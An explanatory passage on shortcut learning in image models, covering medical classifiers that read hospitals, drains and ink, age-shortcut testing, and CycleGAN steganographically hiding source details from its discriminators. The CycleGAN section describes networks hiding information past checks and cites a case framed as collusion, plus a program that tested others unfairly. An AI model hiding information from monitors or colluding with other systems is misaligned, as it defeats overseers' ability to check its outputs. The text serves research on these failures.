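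In ordinary classification, such a trace helps only if it is linked to the labels. Stojnić and colleagues, whose recompression experiment raised test accuracy while making recognition worse, also studied naturally occurring links. They examined encoders, the parts of vision models that turn pictures into lists of numbers, and found that a simple classifier could read JPEG settings and camera details from those numbers far more accurately than by guessing.

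This would be harmless if the traces didn't affect recognition. To test whether they did, the team labelled each test picture using the labels of the pictures most similar to it. In one version, pictures of the correct category had the same JPEG setting as the test picture and all others had a different one. In the second version, pictures of the incorrect categories had the same setting as the test picture. An encoder unaffected by compression would score the same in both versions, but these encoders did not.

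The gap was larger for networks trained on ImageNet-21k than for those trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k. JPEG settings and categories are more closely linked in ImageNet-21k (0.067, against 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, on a scale from 0 to 1). Both links are weak, and the training methods also differed slightly, so this comparison alone doesn't establish the cause. The recompression experiment gives better evidence, because interference grew as the researchers strengthened the link. The network also became better at detecting resizing, camera make and aperture, although the researchers changed only the JPEG settings.

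Camera settings can also be linked to subject matter. Among about 40 million captioned web pictures, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million pictures, with weaker, natural and stronger links between topic and camera settings. Camera type interfered most with the networks trained on the strongest links, which also had the worst recognition.

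Blurring pictures during training reduced the influence of compression and other processing but did little to reduce the influence of camera traces. Adding random colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both. For encoders that are already trained, an extra layer made JPEG settings hard to read from the output while keeping the output close to the original. This worked on several widely used models, including CLIP. Some users may want to keep the traces, because they partly explain how well certain encoders detect AI-generated images.

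### Training a model to produce better maps

An attribution map over pixels is poorly suited to finding a compression trace, because compression affects the whole picture. For a tag or border, though, a map can reveal the cue, and it seems natural to train the model until its map covers the object instead. *Explanation-guided training* does this by adding a second term to the loss:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · (penalty on the attribution map)

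The weight λ sets how much the map matters compared with the label. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (*Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) tested whether this changes what a model relies on. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background linked to the clothing, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. In the main test it matched in only 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

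The team compared two penalties on the attribution map with two methods that changed the pictures. The invariance penalty counted any attribution outside the clothing, while the alignment penalty required the map to resemble the clothing's outline. The sufficiency method trained the model to recognise the clothing on a plain background, and the uncertainty method trained it to give every class the same probability when the clothing was covered.

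Models with better-looking attribution maps did not reliably behave better. The map penalties increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy when the shortcut did not help by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency improved the maps less but raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. In tests on the clothing alone and the shortcut alone, sufficiency also shifted the models towards the clothing most reliably, mainly for the corner square and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label.

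These gains may be slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest accuracy on the same randomised test pictures. They did this for every method, however, so it doesn't explain why sufficiency did better than the others.

Penalising gradient maps during training could improve the maps without changing the model much. A gradient map shows how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Suppose the corner square adds 1/(1 + e^(−u)) to a class's score, where u is 6 for the colour linked to that class and −6 for any other. The linked colour adds 0.9975 and any other adds 0.0025, so the square has a large effect. But the slope at u = 6 is only about 0.0025, so the square would barely appear on the map. A penalty on the map could therefore encourage this flat response without making the model ignore the square. The study didn't test for this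 mechanism, but it did find that map penalties improved gradient-based maps more consistently than maps made by covering parts of the picture and observing the change in output.

Other kinds of map might guide training better. When Tongloy and Jomtarak deleted the 5% of pixels with the most evidence according to their own maps, one model's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 8.7%. Deleting the top 5% on a plain gradient map lowered it only to 65.0%, close to the 70.6% after random deletion. Their model was a simulated optical system, so the difference may be smaller in an ordinary network.

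Checking that a map is faithful to the model doesn't solve the problem either. Dembinsky and colleagues erased pixels in order of importance and measured how soon the prediction changed. A map that highlights the corner square can score very well on this test if the model relies on the square. Conversely, when backgrounds matched the clothing 95% of the time, sufficiency increased both accuracy and reliance on the clothing but lowered the faithfulness score for all six kinds of map.

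Sufficiency is also limited in practice because it needs an outline of the object and a shortcut outside that outline. The gains in accuracy were smaller and less consistent when the shortcut was the colour cast, which covered the clothing as well as the background.

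## Medical classifiers that read the hospital, the treatment or the ink

A medical image contains traces of how it was made. A technician places a metal letter beside the patient to mark left or right, each scanner processes the image in its own way, and a doctor may have inserted a tube or drawn on the skin. These traces often predict the diagnosis, because the mix of patients differs between hospitals and doctors act on what they suspect.

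Researchers usually evaluate medical classifiers by the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's patient-care network. They trained convolutional networks on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

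| Training X-rays | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves separately. The difference comes from pairs in which one patient was at NIH and the other at Mount Sinai. Because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of NIH's, a network can rank most of those pairs correctly just by giving Mount Sinai's X-rays higher scores.

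A short calculation gives the value of this cue. Let a be the share of pneumonia pictures that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of the other pictures that do. A program that scores pictures only by hospital ranks a pair correctly when the pneumonia picture is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. When both come from the same hospital, the scores tie, and a tie counts as half:

AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½(1 + a − b)

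In these collections a is about 0.91 and b is about 0.20, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program on the test images and measured an AUC of 0.861. The program did not use the content of the X-rays, yet its AUC was higher than the 0.805 that the jointly trained network achieved within Mount Sinai.

To use this cue, a network must be able to recognise the hospital from the X-ray. The team trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The metal left-or-right markers were a strong clue, but cropping them out would have left plenty of other evidence. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

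The next experiment tested whether pneumonia networks use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia when it helps. The researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
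|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at each hospital in the pooled data, the network performed about equally well on the pooled test and in Indiana. As the rates moved apart, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. This is good evidence that the networks learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the datasets differed in little else.

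The comparisons between the natural collections are harder to interpret. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUCs are imprecise, and the networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse there than on X-rays from their own hospital. The hospitals also labelled pneumonia differently, and Mount Sinai's labels included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. The jointly trained network had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so the additional data may have helped it even though the pooled score overstated its performance. With a threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, that network correctly cleared 71% of the pneumonia-free X-rays in the pooled test but only 23% in Indiana.

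Building a separate classifier for each hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Another network learned to tell whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, and it made no errors on the test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a classifier could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

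### COVID-19 pictures from separate collections

If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, then a = 1 and b = 0, and predicting from the source alone gives a perfect AUC. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that researchers had built many early COVID-19 classifiers from such data.

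They built a training set in the usual way, from 408 positive X-rays found in scientific publications and other online sources and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their network had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays scored 0.995 on held-out X-rays from the same collections and 0.70 on the first set. Drawing the Spanish positive and negative cases from the same region did not prevent the drop, because they came from separate collections that covered different periods and a different range of hospitals.

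X-rays in publications probably show clearer signs of COVID-19 than those of patients who only had a positive laboratory test, and this difference could instead have caused the gap. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish X-rays, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The gap remained, and it also appeared with simpler networks.

Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-or-right markers, the edges of the X-ray and the position of the shoulders. The researchers checked these cues by editing X-rays. In one COVID-negative X-ray, replacing the marker with one from a positive X-ray raised the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about even. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, and a test on a random sample of other X-rays confirmed that the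 network used the markers more widely.

The researchers then cropped every picture to its central 75%, which removed the text, and retrained the network. Performance on new hospitals did not improve, presumably because the network could use other differences between the sources. In a later version of the study, the team used positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. The AUC on outside data rose from 0.70 to 0.80, even though this collection had about a twentieth as many pictures as the first Spanish one.

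Developers can look for such differences before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether one cue separates positive from negative cases. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Positive and negative cases in those three could still differ in ways the networks did not test. AutoQC, the free software in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, takes a broader approach by surveying a large collection and suggesting which images a person should inspect.

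A test at another hospital, or *external test*, remains one of the most useful checks, because many accidental links between picture and disease change from place to place, but some carry over. In both the American-based and the Spanish data, men made up a larger share of positive cases than of negative ones, and networks could identify a patient's sex accurately. A classifier that used sex as a cue would therefore gain some accuracy from it even in the external test. DeGrave and colleagues judged from several experiments that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, though they could not measure the share directly.

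The faulty classifiers probably affected few patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use was likely to be rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for anything except research.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Some cues carry over to nearly every hospital because doctors everywhere follow similar practices. One is the chest drain, a tube doctors commonly insert to treat *pneumothorax*, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. The drain lets the air out, and it can be easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself.

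Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed showed no chest drain, then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

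That overall figure is a poor guide to the network's clinical value. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is usually out of danger, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening. If a hospital used the network to find new cases, most of the patients would resemble the group on which the network did worst.

The three AUCs are not quite consistent. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same images of people without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. They may have used different comparison images for each group, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

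A lower score on untreated cases also doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, because those cases may be harder to see. In the same study, a hip-fracture network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, a difference that can be explained without a shortcut. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Pneumothorax classifiers performed differently on men and women, and drains were not equally common in the two groups. After the researchers balanced the data by the presence of drains, the difference in performance was no longer significant. They conclude that reliance on drains caused much of the original gap.

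The labels may have encouraged this reliance. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the NIH labels came from written reports and that some positive labels are on images taken after treatment. If the lung has re-expanded by then, the drain may be the only visible feature that still matches the label. The paper repeats its main test on another collection, in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax, so that its result doesn't depend on the NIH labels.

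Testing a pneumothorax classifier at other hospitals might not reveal that it relies on chest drains, because those hospitals insert drains too. Zech and colleagues warned that classifiers that exploit common medical practice could perform well at new hospitals and still be of little use. In an emergency department, the classifier could miss patients with a pneumothorax because they do not yet have a drain.

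Labelling drains takes a radiologist's time, and someone must first think to do it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore tried grouping the pneumothorax images automatically, using the network's internal description of them. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the group with a high error rate and 84% in the group with a low error rate. A radiologist comparing the groups could probably have spotted the difference. The method was less successful on bone X-rays, where the share of images with metal implants was almost the same in both groups.

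Audits that compare patients by age, sex or other recorded details can also miss errors caused by the image itself. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that grouping images by a network's internal representation may not reveal those errors either. Training tends to make networks discard variation irrelevant to the label, so the representation may no longer contain the property that caused the errors.

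### Rulers and surgical ink

A picture can also contain evidence of what a doctor suspected before making a diagnosis. Dermatologists may measure a skin lesion with a ruler or mark it with ink because it worries them. If they do this more often with cancers, a classifier can predict cancer from the ruler or ink instead of from the lesion.

The well-known story about rulers comes from a Stanford team whose skin-cancer network had performed as well as dermatologists in a 2017 study. In a short 2018 commentary, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, Akhila Narla and colleagues wrote that their algorithm appeared more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture contained a ruler. In their data, pictures with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. Unlike the tank legend, this story involves named researchers and a real system, but the evidence for it is a brief remark by the developers,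 not a published experiment that changed only the ruler.

The evidence about ink is stronger. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They compared its output for each of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without violet surgical ink. The ink raised the false-positive rate by about 40 percentage points, so the network wrongly classed roughly 40 more of the harmless moles as melanoma. Attribution maps also linked the ink to the false alarms.

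Each mole served as its own comparison, so differences between marked and unmarked patients can't explain the result. The experiment doesn't show how the network came to respond to ink, although a link between ink and melanoma in its training pictures is a plausible cause. It also tested only one product and few melanomas. The researchers advise against using surgical markers on lesions that a network will analyse, and a clinic that knows about the problem can easily avoid them.

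### Predicting diet from a knee

Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health trained networks on tasks that should have been impossible. The networks predicted from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans and which drank beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the accuracy for beans as moderate and notes that the networks also produced spurious attribution maps.

A network could predict better than chance from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoids refried beans, even though the beans presumably have no visible effect on the knee. It could do so by recognising the clinic, if diets differed between clinics. Suppose there are two clinics, and 60% of the patients who avoid beans attend the first, compared with 40% of the others. By the formula used for pneumonia, sorting patients by clinic alone gives an AUC of ½(1 + 0.6 − 0.4), or 0.6. Age, sex or body size could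 contribute in the same way, since a knee X-ray may contain information about them.

According to Dartmouth Health, the networks relied on differences in X-ray equipment and on markers of the clinical site, and an algorithm could also learn the year a picture was taken. The team's attempts to remove these biases had only marginal success because the networks learned other patterns instead. Cropping the COVID-19 pictures had failed in much the same way.

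Testing whether a network can predict something that X-rays shouldn't show is a useful control. If a network can predict diet from a collection of X-rays, an above-chance score for a disease in that collection is not enough to show that the disease has a visible sign. But this doesn't make every such score suspect. If a classifier identifies a fracture and marks the break in the right place, the correct location supports its result in a way that would never be possible for the bean classifier.

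### Cues that carry real information about risk

A classifier that uses only the visible signs of disease can give less accurate probabilities because it ignores useful information such as age, which affects both a patient's appearance on an X-ray and the probability of many illnesses. Suppose a disease affects 1% of younger patients and 10% of older ones, and a certain shadow is ten times as likely in patients who have the disease. A younger patient with the shadow then has a 9% probability of disease, and an older one 53%. If the two groups are equally large, a classifier that can't take age into account would give 37% for both, which is far too high for the younger patient and too low for the older one.

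Using age can also cause problems. A doctor who assumes the program's 53% comes from the picture alone, and then raises it because the patient is old, counts age twice. A classifier may also give age so much weight that it misses clear signs of disease in a young patient. And its estimates will be wrong at a new hospital where age and the disease are less closely linked.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a method for deciding when such a cue does harm. They define a shortcut as an effect of an attribute such as age that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This is a narrower question than whether the model uses age at all. The test has four steps:

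1. The developers add a second output to the network, which predicts age, and train it together with the output for the disease.
2. They repeat the training many times and vary how strongly the age output affects the shared part of the network. Some settings encourage it to encode age and others push age out.
3. For each version, they measure how accurately a simple model can predict age from the network's internal description, and how much the error rates for the disease change with the patient's age.
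4. They check whether versions that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions of a model to detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs, on the NIH X-rays. Patients with effusion were on average 3.1 years older than those without. The team then made a biased training set with a larger age difference and a balanced one with almost none. The table shows the correlation between a model's error in predicting age and its unfairness. A lower error means the model encoded age more strongly, so a negative correlation means that models which did so were less fair.

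| Training set | Age difference | Average AUC for effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The test gave the expected results, and the sign of a shortcut was strongest in the dataset that the researchers had deliberately biased. Removing age information from models trained on the original dataset made them slightly fairer but lowered their overall performance. Balancing the ages in the training set worked better, making the models fairer without lowering AUC.

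A model can encode age without using it improperly. Some versions trained on the balanced set encoded age about as strongly as versions trained on the biased set, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. But performance changed by only 1.6% per decade of patient age among the balanced versions, compared with 47% among the biased ones. If a network can identify a patient's age, sex or hospital, further tests are therefore needed to determine whether it uses that information improperly.

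The method also showed that encoding race made a classifier for enlarged hearts less fair, and some alternative versions were fairer without losing accuracy. For a skin classifier, it showed no age shortcut in the diagnosis of acne, although acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average and the model was much less sensitive to acne in older people. That finding is less secure because the correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion. The test can't measure how much harm a shortcut does, and it needs a record of the attribute for every patient. For example, nobody had recorded the chest drains in the NIH collection until a radiologist looked for them.

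Whether a classifier should use an informative cue, such as the water behind a bird, depends on the classifier's purpose and on whether the cue will still predict the label in other settings. In medicine, it also depends on whether the doctor already knows what the cue indicates, as with a chest drain.

### Editing a disease into an X-ray

Researchers in the COVID-19 study could swap markers because a marker is a small patch that can be cut out of an image, but changing the signs of a disease requires a more elaborate tool. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combines an existing generator of chest X-rays with an image-editing program. A user supplies a patient's X-ray and names a finding, and RoentMod adds that finding while keeping most of the patient's anatomy. The result is a *counterfactual image*, which shows how the same patient's X-ray might have looked with the disease.

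Two radiology readers examined 800 edited images and judged about 93% of them realistic. For six findings, including pneumonia and lung mass, RoentMod added the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases. It was less reliable for emphysema and small nodules, so the team left those out of the later tests.

The researchers then added one finding at a time to X-rays that showed none and ran four existing models on them. If a model responds only to signs of a hernia, adding fluid to the lungs should not affect its hernia score. In all four models, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. The cue here is another disease, not the hospital, and the models may have learned a general rule that patients who look ill in one way are likely to have other problems.

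Two of the four were foundation models, large models trained on broad data for use in many tasks. Adding almost any disease raised ELIXR-B's scores for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points, measured against its usual range of scores. Ark+ had the weakest shortcuts of the four, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

Some of these changes may have been correct. When RoentMod added fluid to the lungs, the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the pictures, compared with 35% to 50% when it added the other findings. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart could have been responding to one that was visible. The two conditions often occur together, so this makes the pictures more realistic but the test results harder to interpret. The effects on unrelated findings such as hernias are better evidence of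 a shortcut.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on real NIH X-rays and edited ones. The table compares its AUC with that of a public model trained only on real NIH X-rays. PadChest is a Spanish collection that neither model was trained on.

| Finding | NIH, real only | NIH, real and edited | PadChest, real only | PadChest, real and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
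| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

Most of the gains were smaller in Spain, and the score for a lung mass fell slightly. The comparison model was an existing model, so other differences in training may explain part of the improvement. Larger and more varied training data had a greater effect on performance at new hospitals. Ark+ reached 0.877 for pneumonia on PadChest.

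Retraining on the edited pictures also made the model tend to underestimate a disease when another was present. Each edited picture had gained only one disease, and the model appears to have learned that pattern. Adding two or more diseases to some pictures might prevent this, provided that the combinations resemble those in real patients.

### Foundation models and the hospital

The evidence suggests that foundation models in pathology, which convert microscope pictures of tissue into lists of numbers, can still recognise the hospital, an ability RoentMod doesn't test. Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen tested ten of these models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) and found that all ten strongly encoded the medical centre that had supplied the tissue. Biological information outweighed information about the centre in only one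 model, and only slightly.

A diagnostic tool built on such a model may rely on the hospital to predict disease, but it won't necessarily do so, since Brown and colleagues found that a model can encode information without using it. The risk is greatest when the developers' own labelled pictures link the disease to the hospital, as the pneumonia labels did at NIH and Mount Sinai. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that a shortcut in a pretrained model can spread to many tools. Developers can check for this by training a simple classifier to identify the hospital from the model's output and by comparing disease rates between hospitals. They can also test the finished tool on patients from each hospital separately, and on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data.

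## CycleGAN: an image translator that hides the source image in its output

An image translator outputs a whole picture, which can hold more information than a classifier's label or probabilities, including information its designers never asked for. CycleGAN, which Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, can turn an aerial photograph into a street map and the map back into a photograph. Its maps look ordinary, but they contain a faint pattern that CycleGAN can use to restore details that street maps don't show.

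### Training without matched pairs

The most direct way to train such a translator is on pairs, each consisting of a photograph and the map of the same place. CycleGAN needs only a collection of photographs and a separate collection of maps. Like the program that reconstructed damaged leaves, it trains networks against each other. A generator F turns a photograph x into a map Fx, and a generator G turns a map y into a photograph Gy. Two more networks, called discriminators, try to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. If D(y) is the probability that the map discriminator assigns to y being real, training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and F to lower it:

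E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(Fx))]

The discriminator doesn't see the photograph behind a generated map, so F could satisfy it with a convincing map of a different town. CycleGAN therefore adds a *cycle-consistency loss*:

‖GFx − x‖ + ‖FGy − y‖

GFx is the photograph produced by applying F and then G, and the bars stand for the total pixel-by-pixel difference between two pictures. The stated objective is thus to produce realistic pictures and accurate round trips. The designers intended the map to show the photograph's content as visible features, with a road on the map wherever the photograph shows one.

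A street map can't carry all of that content, because it leaves out the colour of roofs, the position of most trees and much else. Suppose two photographs, x₁ and x₂, differ only in where a tree stands, and F gives both the same map y. G then returns a single photograph, Gy, and the two errors satisfy

‖Gy − x₁‖ + ‖Gy − x₂‖ ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Both errors can fall to zero only if F gives the photographs different maps. The discriminator penalises differences that make a map look unrealistic, but it can miss very faint ones, and these can hold a lot of information. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image consists of 196,608 numbers. Raising some by one brightness level out of 256 and leaving the rest unchanged could store about 24 kilobytes, enough for a compressed photograph of that size.

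### Finding the hidden signal

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, showed that CycleGAN hides information about the source image in its output. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. They trained the program for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a photograph that was not in the training data. The photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the area as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared in the photograph reconstructed from the map. The same thing happened with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

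To look for the missing information, the researchers increased the contrast within each small neighbourhood of the generated map. This revealed fine variation in areas that had looked blank. A real map treated the same way did not show this variation.

They then measured how much the reconstruction depended on this variation by adding random noise z to the map:

V = E‖G(Fx + z) − GFx‖

V, averaged over 50 photographs, came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, about three brightness levels, which is too little to see. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had much less effect. Most of the information was therefore in fine variation between pixels rather than in the broad areas of colour that people read as a map. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards much of this fine variation, also destroyed the reconstruction.

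Another experiment tested whether parts of the signal could be combined. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a grass field at one place, and in a second copy of the photograph at another place. They ran both copies through F and subtracted the map of the unedited field, which left the change each tree had caused, Δ′ and Δ″. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a field with both trees. For such small changes, G behaves almost linearly:

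G(Fx + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ GFx + (effect of Δ′) + (effect of Δ″)

The change caused by one tree spread far beyond the tree, although G could still restore the tree when the researchers masked the distant pixels. Adding the same change to the map of a different place did not reliably produce a tree and sometimes produced artefacts, so the code for a tree depends on the map that contains it.

### Training as a continual attack on G

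An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network produce a wrong or chosen output. Chu and colleagues made such examples for G. They chose a target photograph x\*, started from the map of some other place, and repeatedly adjusted the map to reduce

‖Gy − x\*‖

Almost any starting map would do. After adjustments too faint to see, G turned it into the target photograph.

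The cycle-consistency loss contains ‖GFx − x‖, which has the same form, with Fx in place of the adjusted map. Chu and colleagues argue that training therefore amounts to a continual adversarial attack on G, in which F learns to produce the altered maps. Unlike in an ordinary attack, where the target network stays fixed, training also changes G to reduce the same loss, and one way to reduce it is to make G more sensitive to faint signals. They describe this as G cooperating in the attack. As evidence, they report that the alteration needed for a convincing result became smaller during training. This fits their account, although part of the change could reflect G's growing ability to produce convincing photographs.

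*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, presents CycleGAN as a case of collusion between networks. Directly before it is an experiment with three programs, in which one program disturbed the movements of the other two and earned a reward for the gap between their scores. The disturbing program was supposed to test both fairly but pushed one harder than the other.

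The comparison fits in one respect, since F and G reduce a shared loss in a way the discriminators fail to detect. But CycleGAN's designers meant F and G to work together, and objected only to how they did it. "Collusion" here also doesn't imply a plan, because ordinary training on a shared loss is enough to produce the code. Dharna and colleagues also say that the generator hides the photograph instead of learning, for example, which pixels represent a building. The 2017 experiments don't establish this, because they didn't measure the accuracy of the maps, and F could draw buildings correctly while also storing the roof dots.

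### Noise, and a test for hidden information

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, measured accuracy using frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and label maps that give each type of object its own colour. In one example, CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree but still reconstructed it perfectly, so an accurate reconstruction does not guarantee an accurate translation.

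One test for hidden information replaces every colour in a generated label map with the nearest colour from the official palette. This removes faint variation but keeps the visible labels. If the reconstruction of the source image then gets much worse, it must have relied on the faint variation.

They tried two repairs. One adds noise z to the map Fx before it goes into G, so the loss becomes ‖G(Fx + z) − x‖. The other adds a discriminator that takes a photograph and its reconstruction together and has to identify the real one, because traces of the hidden code should be easier to detect when both pictures show the same scene. The table gives results for the game frames, including those for pix2pix, a translator trained on matched pairs.

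| Method | Rise in error after restoring palette colours | Sensitivity to noise | Accuracy of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 446.9 | 22.6% |
| With added noise | 9.2 | 94.2 | 24.0% |
| With the guessing discriminator | 11.4 | 212.6 | 23.7% |
| Pix2pix | – | – | 40.4% |

Both repairs greatly reduced the hidden information but raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. Chu and colleagues had suggested that preventing the hiding might force the networks to learn more meaningful correspondences. These results only weakly support that idea, and pix2pix's far better score suggests that the lack of paired training images affected accuracy more than the hiding did. UNIT, another translator trained without pairs, showed a rise of only 6.4 in the palette test, yet its labels were just 7.5% accurate.

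Bashkirova and colleagues also found a hidden signal in a task that did not require one. They translated between images of two computer-generated actors who performed the same actions against the same background, so each image of one actor had exactly one counterpart. Adding noise during training reduced the sensitivity score from 6.5 to 1.1 and the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2. An accurate round trip requires hiding information when there is a mismatch in information between the two sets of images, but the cycle loss can evidently encourage hiding even without a mismatch.

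The noise repair assumes that noise will destroy the hidden signal but leave visible features intact. In theory, noise only reduces how much information the hidden signal can carry. Each number in a picture can carry up to ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, where S and N are the power of the signal and of the noise. If signal and noise have equal power, a 256-by-256-pixel picture could still hold about 12 kilobytes. The user also has to decide how much noise to add. Bashkirova and colleagues chose the lowest level at which details such as road texture stopped reappearing, so they had to know which details a correct map would lose.

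Other ways of disturbing the intermediate picture work less well. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) reports that flipping, rotating or recolouring it did not stop the hiding. Adding noise helped somewhat, but the edited faces lost fine detail.

### An extra channel, or no return trip

Designers can also store the information separately instead of disrupting the signal. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, beside red, green and blue, to hold details such as roof colours and tree positions, so that the network need not encode them in the visible picture.

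*Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of this idea for tasks such as turning outlines of shoes into photographs. An additional network compares a photograph with its generated outline and records the information missing from the outline in a list of numbers, z. The return generator receives both the outline and z. Another discriminator trains this additional network to produce lists that resemble random draws from a standard bell curve, so a user can draw a new z and get a different shoe from the same outline.

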